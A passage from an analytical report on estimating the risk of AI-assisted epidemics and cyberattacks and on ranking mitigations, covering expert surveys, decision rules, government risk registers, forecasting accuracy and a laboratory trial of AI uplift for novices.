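In March and April 2025, six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters made estimates with Righetti's model. The experts included people who had published differing views on biological risk. The organisers advised everyone to spend about five hours on the task. Each participant gave a 5th and a 95th percentile for each factor, saw the total these implied, and then gave a final estimate, which could differ from that total. Afterwards, they read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and could revise their own.

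Several reviewers used the final estimate to depart from the model's total, though the model remained a reasonable approximation of their views.

| | Annual risk without AI | Annual risk with AI | Annual deaths without AI | Annual deaths with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Six experts only | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5,000 | 7,000 |

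As Righetti emphasises, the groups' ranges largely match his, but this is partly because the ranges are so wide. Some individual reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. The differences between the central estimates are large enough to affect a decision. OpenAI's safety framework sets $100 billion as the level of "severe harm". At $8.75 million per death, Righetti's 12,000 additional deaths come to just above that level, the reviewers' 6,000 to $53 billion and the experts' 2,000 to $18 billion.

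The experts' medians are also hard to reconcile, since the risk triples while deaths rise by only 40%, possibly because the medians come from different people. Fitting curves to the experts' ranges doesn't solve the problem. Their interval for deaths runs from 58 to 237,000 without AI and from 500 to 550,000 with it, so it is proportionally much wider without AI. Lognormal curves with these widths and the published medians would average about 122,000 deaths without AI and 67,000 with it, as if AI almost halved the death toll. A trustworthy average for this group would require the individual answers.

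The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, which probably drew their answers towards his. The institute's survey did not have that problem, but it is not independent evidence either, because Righetti co-wrote it, used its results in his model and recruited the five superforecasters from its participants.

The two studies' estimates can still be checked against each other. The survey's specialists estimated a 1.25% risk of an epidemic from all human causes if half of non-experts could make influenza. If half of graduates could do so in Righetti's model, and every other factor stayed as in his AI scenario, lone attackers by themselves would have about a 3.6% chance of causing an epidemic each year. Nearly all of the epidemics in his model kill more than 100,000 people, so the studies' different definitions of an epidemic explain little of the gap. The specialists may expect fewer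 people to try, or they may think that influenza made by a novice would seldom spread. Asking them to estimate both factors would show which explanation is right.

### The Homeland Security assessment and its critics

The US Department of Homeland Security faced many of the same problems two decades ago. Its Bioterrorism Risk Assessment of 2006 ranked biological agents by risk, to help the government decide which countermeasures to pay for. The department's analysts divided an attack into a long series of steps, including the choices terrorists would make, and used experts' estimates of each step's probability.

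In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, published a severe review subtitled *A Call for Change*. The committee found mathematical and statistical mistakes, and models far more detailed than the data could support. It also objected to how the assessment represented terrorists' behaviour, and advised the department not to base decisions on the results until it had corrected these faults.

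The objection about behaviour also applies to other assessments. Terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can see a defence and choose something else, so experts' probabilities for terrorists' choices hold only for the defences the experts had in mind. When the government acts on a ranking based on those probabilities, it changes the defences and therefore the probabilities.

Suppose a group planning an attack can choose between two methods. Experts think it has an 80% chance of choosing method A, which would kill 1,000 people on average, and a 20% chance of choosing B, which would kill 800. The expected toll is 960. If a new defence makes A impossible and the analyst leaves the other figures alone, the toll falls to 160, a reduction of 83%. But if the group switches to B, the toll is 800 and the reduction is only 17%. The error from ignoring this switch is greatest for the most popular method, which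 a ranking by expected harm would put first.

Brown and Cox went further in 2011, arguing that even perfectly calibrated experts can give probabilities that differ from those on which attackers act. Terrorists may know which methods they have tried, which guards they can bribe, and other things that the defender's experts do not. Brown and Cox recommended choosing defences that work acceptably across many possible attacker beliefs.

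Defenders of probabilities reasonably answer that an expert's 80% expresses the expert's uncertainty about a terrorist's choice, not randomness in the choice itself. The expert can also give a different figure for each defence under consideration. The alternative is to model the attacker as someone who picks the best option, as in game theory. But the analyst then needs to know what the attacker wants, knows and can do, which also takes expert judgement, and real terrorists often choose badly. Ezell and colleagues, who examined the dispute in 2010, thought that no single method was likely to be sufficient.

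Righetti concludes from this literature that modelers should keep their models simple, discuss the threat in words as well as numbers, and include experts who represent the range of opinion. His six factors are a clear improvement on the department's long chain of steps because a reader can find the doubtful factors.

### How the objection applies to the AI studies

The objection is weaker for a large population of lone attackers than for one well-informed organisation. Most individuals will not study the government's defences and compare every option, so it is sensible to describe them with a rate of attempts per million people. The main problem with Righetti's rate is that there are so few cases to estimate it from. He accounts for attackers' response to AI by doubling the rate among non-specialists, and suggests that future models should link the chance of success to the number of people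 who try. With that link, mitigations could also reduce the number of attempts, because people who expect to fail may never start.

Participants in the institute's survey judged the total risk again with the mitigations in place, so specialists could account for attackers who try to get around them. It is unclear from the 0.4% estimate whether they did. Attackers refused by one AI system may turn to a less protected one, and a rule that applies only in major economies leaves suppliers elsewhere. A specialist who considered only attackers giving up would overestimate how much harm the policies would prevent.

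It would also help to ask experts what attackers would do after a safeguard blocks them. Suppose 60 of every 100 would-be attackers who plan to use AI rely on the protected system, and its safeguards stop all 60. If they all give up, the number of AI-assisted attackers falls by 60%. If half of them switch to an equally useful system, the number falls by 30%, which could move the safeguard well down a list of mitigations.

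## From harm ranges to a ranking of mitigations

A budget needs a ranking of mitigations, not of risks, because the largest harm may be one that nobody knows how to reduce cheaply.

Suppose a government can pay for one of three mitigations that cost the same. Experts estimate the annual harm at $2 billion to $20 billion from AI-assisted cyberattacks and $0.1 billion to $200 billion from AI-assisted epidemics.

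| Mitigation | Effect | Harm avoided, low case | Harm avoided, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Halves the cyber harm | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Y | Cuts the biological harm by 30% | $0.03 billion | $60 billion |
| Z | Cuts both harms by 10% | $0.21 billion | $22 billion |

The table is based on the assumption that cyber and biological harm are either both low or both high, as they might be if both depend mainly on how much AI helps attackers. If *p* is the probability of the high case, the expected cyber harm is 2 + 18*p* and the expected biological harm is 0.1 + 199.9*p*, in billions of dollars.

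At a *p* of 1.5%, the biological harm is larger than the cyber harm, $3.1 billion a year against $2.3 billion. But X, the cyber mitigation, would avoid $1.14 billion a year, and Y, the biological one, would avoid $0.93 billion, so X is the better purchase.

### Four rules

Decision-makers can order the three mitigations by any of four common rules.

1. Expected harm avoided per unit of cost: weight the harm avoided in each case by the probability of that case, add the results and divide by the cost.
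2. Best result in the worst case: look only at each mitigation's worst outcome, and pick the mitigation whose worst outcome is least bad.
3. Smallest maximum regret: for each case, work out how much less a mitigation avoids than the best choice for that case, and pick the mitigation whose largest shortfall is smallest.
4. Better at both ends: prefer one mitigation to another only if it avoids more harm in the low case and in the high case.

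Under the first rule, X avoids 1 + 9*p* and Y avoids 0.03 + 59.97*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.97/50.97, or about 1.9%. X comes first if the high case is less likely than that, and Y if it is more likely. Z never comes first, because it beats X only when *p* is above 6.2%, where Y avoids far more than either.

The second rule gives opposite answers depending on whether the outcome is the harm that remains or the harm avoided. Remaining harm is greatest in the high case, where X leaves $210 billion, Z $198 billion and Y $160 billion, so Y ranks first. The harm avoided is smallest in the low case, where X avoids the most and so ranks first. Anyone who publishes a "worst-case" ranking has to state which outcome they used.

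Y is the best choice under the regret rule by a wide margin. The government would give up $0.97 billion a year if it chose Y and the low case were true, and $50 billion if it chose X and the high case were true. Z's largest regret is $38 billion. Like the worst-case rule, the regret rule doesn't depend on how probable each case is.

The fourth rule does not rank these three, since X avoids the most harm at the low end and Y at the high end, with Z between them at both. It is still worth applying first, because it removes options without any argument about probabilities. For example, a fourth mitigation that cost the same and cut the cyber harm by 40% would avoid less harm than X at both ends, so it could be dropped.

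When costs differ, ranking mitigations by expected harm avoided per dollar can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose *p* is 10%, X costs $0.5 billion and Y costs $3 billion. X then avoids $3.80 of expected harm per dollar and Y avoids $2.00, but X's expected net benefit after costs is $1.4 billion and Y's is $3 billion. If the government can carry out only one of the two and can afford either, it should choose Y. The ratio is the right criterion for choosing many small measures within a fixed budget.

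### How much the example depends on its assumptions

The 2% threshold follows from assuming that the two harms are either both high or both low. Suppose instead that experts give the high cyber figure a 50% chance of being right, regardless of whether the biological harm is high or low. X then avoids $5.5 billion on average, and Y is better only if the high biological figure has more than about a 9% chance of being right.

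Two cases also represent a range only crudely. If the ends of each range are treated as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, X avoids an average of $4.0 billion a year, Z $7.3 billion and Y $19.3 billion. Much of Y's lead comes from losses above $200 billion. If the analyst counts any loss above that amount as $200 billion, Y avoids $7.9 billion a year, still about twice as much as X.

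The most doubtful assumption is that Y removes 30% of the harm in both cases. The biological harm may be high because capable attackers are involved, and they are the most likely to get around a safeguard. If Y removed less than 5% of the harm in the high case, it would avoid less than $10 billion there, and X would be better in both cases.

The ranking also changes once the government has bought a mitigation. At a *p* of 8%, Y avoids $4.8 billion, Z $2.0 billion and X $1.7 billion. After Y has cut the biological harm, Z has less left to reduce and would avoid $1.5 billion. X would still avoid $1.7 billion, so it moves ahead of Z. A government that expects to buy several mitigations should recalculate the ranking after each choice.

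### Asking for the reduction itself

An analyst might estimate the effect of Y by asking experts for the biological harm without it ($0.1 billion to $200 billion) and with it ($0.07 billion to $140 billion), then subtracting. Under the usual rule for subtracting ranges, the low end is the lowest figure without Y minus the highest with it, and the high end is the highest figure without Y minus the lowest with it. The result runs from Y adding $139.9 billion of harm to Y avoiding $199.9 billion, even though every expert believes that Y cuts the harm by exactly 30%. The error comes from comparing a mild world without Y to a severe world with it.

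Subtracting low from low and high from high gives the right answer here, but not in general. Suppose the annual harm is equally likely to be $1 billion, $10 billion or $100 billion, and a mitigation works only in the middle case, where it cuts the harm to $1 billion. The range is $1 billion to $100 billion with or without the mitigation, so the subtraction gives zero, but the mitigation avoids $3 billion a year on average.

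Averages can be subtracted safely, but small changes to a wide range can greatly change the average calculated from it. With lognormal curves, the biological harm averages $64.5 billion without Y and $45.2 billion with it, a reduction of $19.3 billion. If the experts round their second range slightly, to $0.05 billion to $150 billion, the reduction shrinks by two-fifths, to $11.6 billion. Separate ranges also produced the odd result in Righetti's study, where the curves fitted to six experts' answers made AI appear to almost halve the death toll.

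It is better to ask each expert by what percentage Y would lower the harm if the harm is near the low end, and by what percentage if it is near the high end. The analyst can then draw a level of harm and the matching reduction from the same expert in each run of a simulation. This also shows whether the uncertainty is mainly about the size of the harm or about whether the mitigation works, which helps in deciding what to investigate.

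### When research is worth more than acting at once

The value of information is how much a decision would improve with better knowledge. It depends on whether that knowledge could change the choice, so a wide harm range does not by itself justify more research.

Suppose *p* is 5%. Without further research, the government should choose Y, which avoids $3.03 billion of harm a year on average. If a study could reveal which case is true, the government would choose X in the low case and Y in the high case, and would avoid an average of 0.95 × $1 billion + 0.05 × $60 billion, or $3.95 billion a year. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth $0.92 billion a year. Even at the *p* where it is worth most, around 1.9%, it is worth only $0.95 billion a year, although the high biological estimate is 2,000 times the low one. The value is small because choosing Y when the low case is true costs little.

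Real studies are sometimes wrong, and their value falls quickly as they become less accurate. A study that gives the right answer 80% of the time in either case is worth $0.24 billion a year. One that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing, because even after it points to the low case, the high case has a probability of 2.2% and the government would still choose Y.

If the study takes a year and the government does nothing in the meantime, the $3.03 billion of harm that Y would have avoided still occurs. Waiting for perfect knowledge is then worthwhile only if the choice will stand for more than about 4.3 years, including the year of the study. Starting Y at once and switching later if necessary is better than both options if switching costs little. Waiting makes more sense for mitigations that are hard to reverse, such as a treaty or a new laboratory.

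Studying the mitigation may be more useful than studying the harm. If Y is equally likely to work as described or to fail because attackers get around it completely, it avoids $1.51 billion on average, barely more than X's $1.45 billion. Finding out whether Y works would then be worth $0.73 billion a year, not far below the $0.94 billion for finding out which harm case is true. But researchers can test whether a screening system catches dangerous orders, while they have no comparable way to find out how many people will try to start an epidemic.

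### Ranking risks: the Delphi study of 272 experts

Published rankings of AI risks and mitigations are much rougher than this example. Saeri and colleagues' study, published in June 2026, is the broadest. Its panel of 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed every round. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

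The panel's estimates with and without "pragmatic mitigations" show that ranking risks by danger can give a different order from ranking them by how much mitigation reduces them. The table gives the mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 for four of the highest-rated risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 |
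| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% | 7 |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 10 |

Competition is the smallest of these risks, but its fall is tied for the largest in absolute terms. It drops by more than half, compared with about 43% for weapons and cyberattacks.

These falls are averaged over experts who answered both questions, so the subtraction is valid, but the results are harder to interpret. Saeri and colleagues offer three explanations for why probabilities fell furthest for the more probable catastrophes. Experts may find those risks easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or a high probability may have more room to fall. The study's design can't separate these explanations, so a large fall is weak evidence that extra money should go to that risk.

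The researchers acknowledge that they did not ask which mitigations would work, how feasible they are or what they would cost. They describe their ranking as one of perceived danger, and suggest a separate Delphi study to rate mitigations for effectiveness and tractability.

Two features of the questionnaire also make it unsuitable for choosing between X and Y. It puts cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI in a single category. Its scale of financial losses has a gap between "severe", which ends at $10 billion, and "catastrophic", which begins at $100 billion. A loss of $20 billion, the high cyber figure in the example, falls in this gap.

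The study's summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, draws the stronger conclusion that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years demands substantial mitigations, because most risk-governance frameworks would treat it as intolerable. This threshold rule requires action on every risk above 10% but does not set the order of action. The choice of threshold matters because five of the 24 risks stayed above 10% with mitigations in place, most of them by only one or two percentage points. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the threshold.

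### Ranking mitigations by agreement

In an older survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether they agreed that each of 27 mitigations would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. Two of these kinds are close to cyber and biological misuse: disruption of critical sectors, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

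Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had the most support, with 70% to 91% agreement depending on the risk. Pre-release risk assessments (70% to 86%) and pre-release outside audits (62% to 87%) had nearly as much. Identity checks on users had less support, at about 62% for critical sectors and 70% for the group that includes biological risks. At least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible.

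Experts can agree that a measure works even if it would avoid little harm. Suppose every expert expects one measure to cut harm by 5%. For a second measure, 60% of the experts expect a cut of 50% and the rest expect none. The average expected cut is 5% for the first and 30% for the second, yet ranking measures by the share of experts who think they work puts the first on top. This may partly explain why incident reporting ranks well, since few people would call it useless.

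Uuk and colleagues did not ask about costs either, and they told the experts to assume that each measure would be legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators. Identity checks that work under those conditions might achieve much less in practice. The experts had the AI systems of 2024 in mind, and only 7.9% of them came from industry. The survey is best read as a list of measures whose costs and effects are worth estimating properly.

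### Ranking by importance and effort

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, came closer to the rule of expected harm avoided per unit of cost. They wanted to find the best projects for protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage and for defending against AI-enabled attacks. Fourteen experts at a workshop rated the importance of 68 projects from 1 to 5. Seven others rated the effort each would take, and two researchers counted how many substantial efforts already existed. The score was:

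cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term divides the credit equally among everyone working on a project, including the newcomer. If three groups are already drafting a standard, a fourth gets credit for a quarter of the standard's value.

The orders by importance and by cost-effectiveness are very different. Only two projects were in the top ten of both.

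| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.9 | 0.18 |
| Protecting AI models while they run, using secure hardware | 42.7 | 0.02 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.8 | 1.74 |
| Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.1 | 0.84 |
| Specifications for expert security testing | 18.0 | 1.27 |
| Online hub of security resources | 8.8 | 2.29 |

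The hub ranks first on cost-effectiveness because it is easy, even though the experts rated it less than a fifth as important as the deterrence strategy. This is again a weakness of ranking by a ratio, since a government that worked down the right-hand column would soon finish the easy projects but leave most of the problem unsolved.

The importance scores depend heavily on how the researchers converted the ratings. They replaced 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the wording of the scoring guide, so raising a rating from 4 to 5 adds 90 points. If all 14 participants rated a project, one person raising their rating this way would add 6.4 points to its average, enough to lift research on secure code generation from fifth place to first. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings and that small panels are sensitive to individual judgements.

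A scale like this is reasonable, because if the best projects are ten times as valuable as good ones, an ordinary 1-to-5 average would hide the difference. But the experts never said how many times more valuable a 5 was than a lower score. Asking them to estimate the harm avoided, in dollars or deaths, would have provided that information directly.

Three of the paper's writers also have a financial interest in the results because they work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits. Irregular's researchers helped design the method, and the two projects closest to its business score well on cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses this, and RAND, the other main organisation involved, had independent reviewers check for bias. The workshop participants supplied the importance scores, which limits how much the financial interest could have shaped the ranking.

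None of these three studies started from a range of harm. The studies of worms and epidemics described earlier estimated the effect of particular mitigations on a defined harm, but did not compare the mitigations on cost.

### Governments' reasonable worst case

Governments have long planned for emergencies using something close to a high estimate. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a classified assessment, lists the most serious threats and hazards facing the country. It describes each with a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the event excluding highly unlikely extremes. According to an internal method note published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials should make each scenario "challenging yet plausible" and specific enough to compare with others.

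According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials then score the scenario from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, and expert panels review the results. The scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen assumes that half the population falls ill. It has an impact score of 5 and a likelihood of 5–25%.

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, from an earlier edition, explains that this percentage is the chance of the worst-case scenario itself happening at least once in the period, not the chance of a pandemic of any size. The reasonable worst case is therefore more informative than a worst case without probabilities, but it is still not a percentile of an expert's range.

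Officials also use different periods, assessing natural hazards and accidents over five years and malicious acts over two, because threats from attackers change faster. A likelihood of 5–25% therefore means about 1–6% a year for a pandemic but about 3–13% a year for a cyberattack. Two risks in the same square of the chart can differ more than twofold in annual probability.

The new edition of the UK's National Risk Register includes attacks on data centres, water companies and police systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the data-centre scenario has a likelihood of 5–25%, with up to 200 deaths and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* links the additions to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI, but the published likelihoods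 do not show how much AI adds to them, so a government could not use them to value a safeguard on an AI system.

The scenarios also leave out the expected harm from milder events. Suppose the reasonable worst case for a type of attack has a 2% chance of happening in a year and would cost $20 billion, while a lesser version has a 60% chance and would cost $1 billion. The lesser version contributes $0.6 billion to the expected annual harm, compared with $0.4 billion from the worst case. Yet a programme that prevented all the lesser attacks would not change the register's entry.

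This matters little for its main purpose. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* explains that departments and local emergency planners use the scenarios to write response plans and build the capacity to carry them out. A hospital deciding how many beds it might need in a pandemic has to know how bad things could plausibly get, which an average year wouldn't show. But an estimate of the plausible worst case is a poor guide to whether to spend the next million pounds on beds or on screening DNA orders.

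Planners also prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of power or a surge of patients. Counting the harm this avoids outside AI misuse can move a measure like Z up the ranking. Suppose Z also removes 10% of $30 billion a year in harm from accidents and ordinary crime unrelated to AI. It then avoids $3.21 billion in the low case and $25 billion in the high case. Z now ranks above X in both cases, and above Y unless the high case has a probability above about 8%.

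### Whether the high estimate should decide

The main argument for ranking mitigations by the high estimate of harm is that preparing too little can cost far more than preparing too much. In the example, preparing for an epidemic that was never likely wastes less than $1 billion a year, while failing to prepare for a likely one costs $50 billion. Experts' ranges also tend to be too narrow, so the true 95th percentile is probably higher than the one they give. And dollar values understate some losses, because a country can recover from ten bad years more easily than from one catastrophe.

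That last point justifies giving severe losses extra weight, but not ignoring everything else. If the government counts each dollar lost in the high case as two, the probability at which Y overtakes X falls from 1.9% to about 1%. The low case and the probability still affect the ranking, and ministers can argue openly about whether two is the right weight.

The objection is that the high estimate usually has the least evidence behind it. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, while the experts' average severity scores were close together. Someone with no new facts about epidemics could raise the high biological figure from $200 billion to $2 trillion just by guessing more pessimistically, and Y would then overtake X at a probability of 0.16% instead of 1.9%.

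A rule based on the high estimate also gives specialists a reason to avoid research that could narrow their range. Suppose research narrows the biological range from $0.1–200 billion to $1–20 billion, with the same central value of about $4.5 billion. Y now avoids $0.3 billion to $6 billion, so X is better at both ends. If the narrower range is right, the government should choose X. But the biologists who did the research then lose their funding to the cyber specialists, which may discourage others from doing similar work.

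The high figures should be compared only if they mean the same thing. Comparing a 95th percentile for cyber harm with a reasonable worst case for an epidemic will favour whichever field's experts were asked for the more extreme number. If $200 billion is a 95th percentile, the experts have put a 5% chance on losses at least that large, well above the 2% needed in the simple example. If it is a worst case with no probability attached, the government should ask the experts whether they would put its chance above 2%, and why, before spending the money on Y.

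## How far the estimates can be checked

Before paying for a mitigation because experts gave a high estimate of biological harm, a government would want to know how often those experts are right. The experts in these studies have hardly any outcomes to check their estimates against, whereas weather forecasters have hundreds a year. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the same problem for threats to humanity's survival, where feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for the distant outcomes are hard to find.

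### Why quiet years settle so little

Suppose one specialist puts the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, the two medians from the 2025 biological survey. A year without such an epidemic is 99.7% likely on the first estimate and 98.5% likely on the second. Someone who began that year with equal confidence in both would end it 50.3% confident in the first. It would take about 190 such years in a row to favour the lower figure by ten to one, whereas a single epidemic would favour the higher figure by five to one.

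Scoring rules don't solve the problem, because in a year when the harm doesn't occur, the expert who gave the lowest probability gets the best score, and one who said zero gets a perfect score. Even if the true risk is 1.5% a year, an expert who said 0.3% will score better than one who said 1.5% in 98.5% of years. Adding experts doesn't help much either, because they are all forecasting the same outcome.

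Many of the estimates are also conditional. Experts in the worm survey gave a 41% chance of a $10 billion attack in 2026 if a study at the end of 2025 found Elite Exploit Uplift. If no study finds it, a year without a major worm is no evidence against the 41% estimate.

If a mitigation prevents epidemics, it is hard to show afterwards that it was needed. Suppose AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza and a government introduces both mitigations from the biological survey. Ten years without an epidemic would be 96% likely if the specialists' estimate of 0.4% a year was right, and 88% likely if the mitigations did nothing and the risk stayed at 1.25% a year. Ministers could cite such a decade as proof either that the mitigations were a waste of money or that they had worked. Companies that screen DNA orders could at least report how many suspicious ones they refused, though refusing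 an order does not necessarily prevent an epidemic.

Some catastrophes won't be on any questionnaire, so a panel could be perfectly calibrated on every listed scenario and still miss the one that happens. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts have not anticipated many of the risks from advanced AI, and that the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience, which they call the "Lucretius problem", makes those risks harder to anticipate.

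Estimates of more frequent harms are easier to test. Halstead and Righetti count only two worms since 2009 that cost at least $1 billion, and both struck in 2017, so there were none in the eight years from 2018 to 2025. The experts' medians in the worm survey, put through the risk model, implied a baseline chance of about 38% a year. At that rate, the chance of eight years without such a worm is 2%. It is 9% at the superforecasters' rate of 26%, and 71% at the researchers' own rate of 4.2%. This suggests that the experts' calculated baseline is too high, although their answers described the attackers and AI systems of 2025, which may be more dangerous than those of 2018. The better fit of the researchers' estimate is only weak evidence for it, since they knew about the eight years without such a worm when they chose their figures.

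### Dates that came too early

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are much easier to check than forecasts of harm, and several have already failed.

Participants in the 2025 biological survey predicted when AI would pass the tests on which their conditional estimates depended. One test required AI to match the best of five teams of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and most participants expected this only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then compared AI systems with the virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also passed another test, which used long written questions about biological threats.

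Forecasters in the 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, those whose outcomes were known. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. In one of these results, AI reached gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

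These forecasters have mostly underestimated progress in AI, but they have not underestimated every technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Underestimating AI matters for harm estimates because a forecast for 2028 includes a guess about what AI will be able to do by then. A specialist who thinks a dangerous capability is six years away will give it almost no weight in that forecast.

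The worm survey's dates may prove wrong in the same way. The median expert expected Elite Exploit Uplift in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. When respondents answered, leading models were good at finding software flaws but weak at writing code to exploit them. Claude Mythos does not have that weakness, and Halstead and Righetti now call both medians conservative.

But they do not think AI has met the bar, because no version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards was publicly available when they wrote, and they had not studied its abilities in depth. Their first reason is debatable. The bar concerns what hackers can do with access to leading models, and researchers could test that with an unreleased version without those safeguards. The survey's default assumption of open-weight release is a separate matter. Forecasters who agree about every fact could still disagree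 about whether the date has passed if they read the question differently.

Later evidence also points to an early date. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper said Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were superhuman at persistent cyberattacks and at finding vulnerabilities. He expects open-weight models, which trail the leading closed ones by about six months, to have the same cyber abilities by around Christmas 2026. That would remove the first reason for thinking the bar has not been met, but only a trial with real hackers could show whether a quarter of those with moderate skill can write elite exploits within three months.

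### A laboratory trial and the forecasts of it

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran such a trial in biology, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks of four-hour sessions to complete tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups: 76 could use the internet without AI, and 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models, with the models' safety filters switched off. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The main question was how many would finish a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy.

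Five people in the group without AI finished it (6.6%), compared with four in the group with AI (5.2%). The available models included o3, which had matched the virologists on the written test.

Parry and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these success rates. The table gives their median forecasts and the rates the trial's designers assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

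| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trial designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were closest on both rates, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was to learn. The differences between the groups are not statistically significant, but when the researchers resampled the answers, the order stayed the same in more than 75% of the samples.

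The superforecasters were still wrong about the AI group. If the true success rate with AI had been 16%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about 0.4%.

The ranking changes if one scores the proportional effect of AI instead of the success rates. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the success rate, while the virologists' medians imply an increase of a third. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI raised success on the core sequence by a factor of 1.32, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists' figure almost exactly matches that estimate, but the range also includes the superforecasters' figure. A risk model requires both the starting rate and the effect of AI, so an analyst who relied on one group for both would get one of them wrong.

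The trial is also weaker evidence that AI was useless than the two headline percentages suggest. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. More people succeeded with AI than without it in four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure before failing.

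Still, the trial can rule out some large effects. Righetti, one of its senior authors, used a threshold in his model of lone attackers at which AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make influenza. The trial's tasks were easier than making influenza, since the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some steps. A simple 95% range for the difference between the two groups is about −9 to +6 percentage points. The AI models of mid-2025 therefore probably did not reach Righetti's threshold, at least for novices with only eight weeks.

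Newer models may do better, partly because the participants struggled where the AI models made factual errors, which developers can reduce. More than half of the participants managed to keep cells healthy by eye even without AI, although many specialists had expected such tacit knowledge to be the main obstacle. They had much more trouble assembling DNA, for which the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues mention later specialised systems that make fewer of these errors, and warn against using the study's results as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

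The missed dates and the trial together suggest that forecasters predicted too late a date for AI to do well on the written test and too early a date for it to help in the laboratory. These errors partly offset each other in an estimate of harm, so a panel could be roughly right about the risk of an epidemic despite being wrong about both steps. Correcting only one of the errors might make the estimate worse.

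### Whether accuracy carries over to harm

The forecasters who best predicted how novices would perform in the laboratory trial still disagreed widely about epidemic risk. Had they shared a distinctive view, that would have been a reason to favour their estimate. Parry and colleagues ranked the forecasters by their accuracy on 12 questions with known outcomes and examined the top fifth, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Before the results came out, this group's median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. The middle half of the group's estimates ranged from 0.01% to about 0.7%, a factor of about 70.

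Few forecasters changed their estimates of the risk much after learning the results. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, even though the full panel had overestimated novices' success rate with AI fivefold. The small change may be reasonable, because novices are only one of the sources of risk that the question covered.

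The second survey's estimates were also closer together. By then the forecasters had seen both the trial's results and each other's answers, so the range could have narrowed because they learned from the results or because they copied each other.

The larger test is the 2022 tournament, where the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. Part of the reason may be that 38 questions measure accuracy poorly, and random error in the scores can hide a real link. Nobody can yet use short-term accuracy to decide whose estimate to trust, but the result doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant to judgements of catastrophe.

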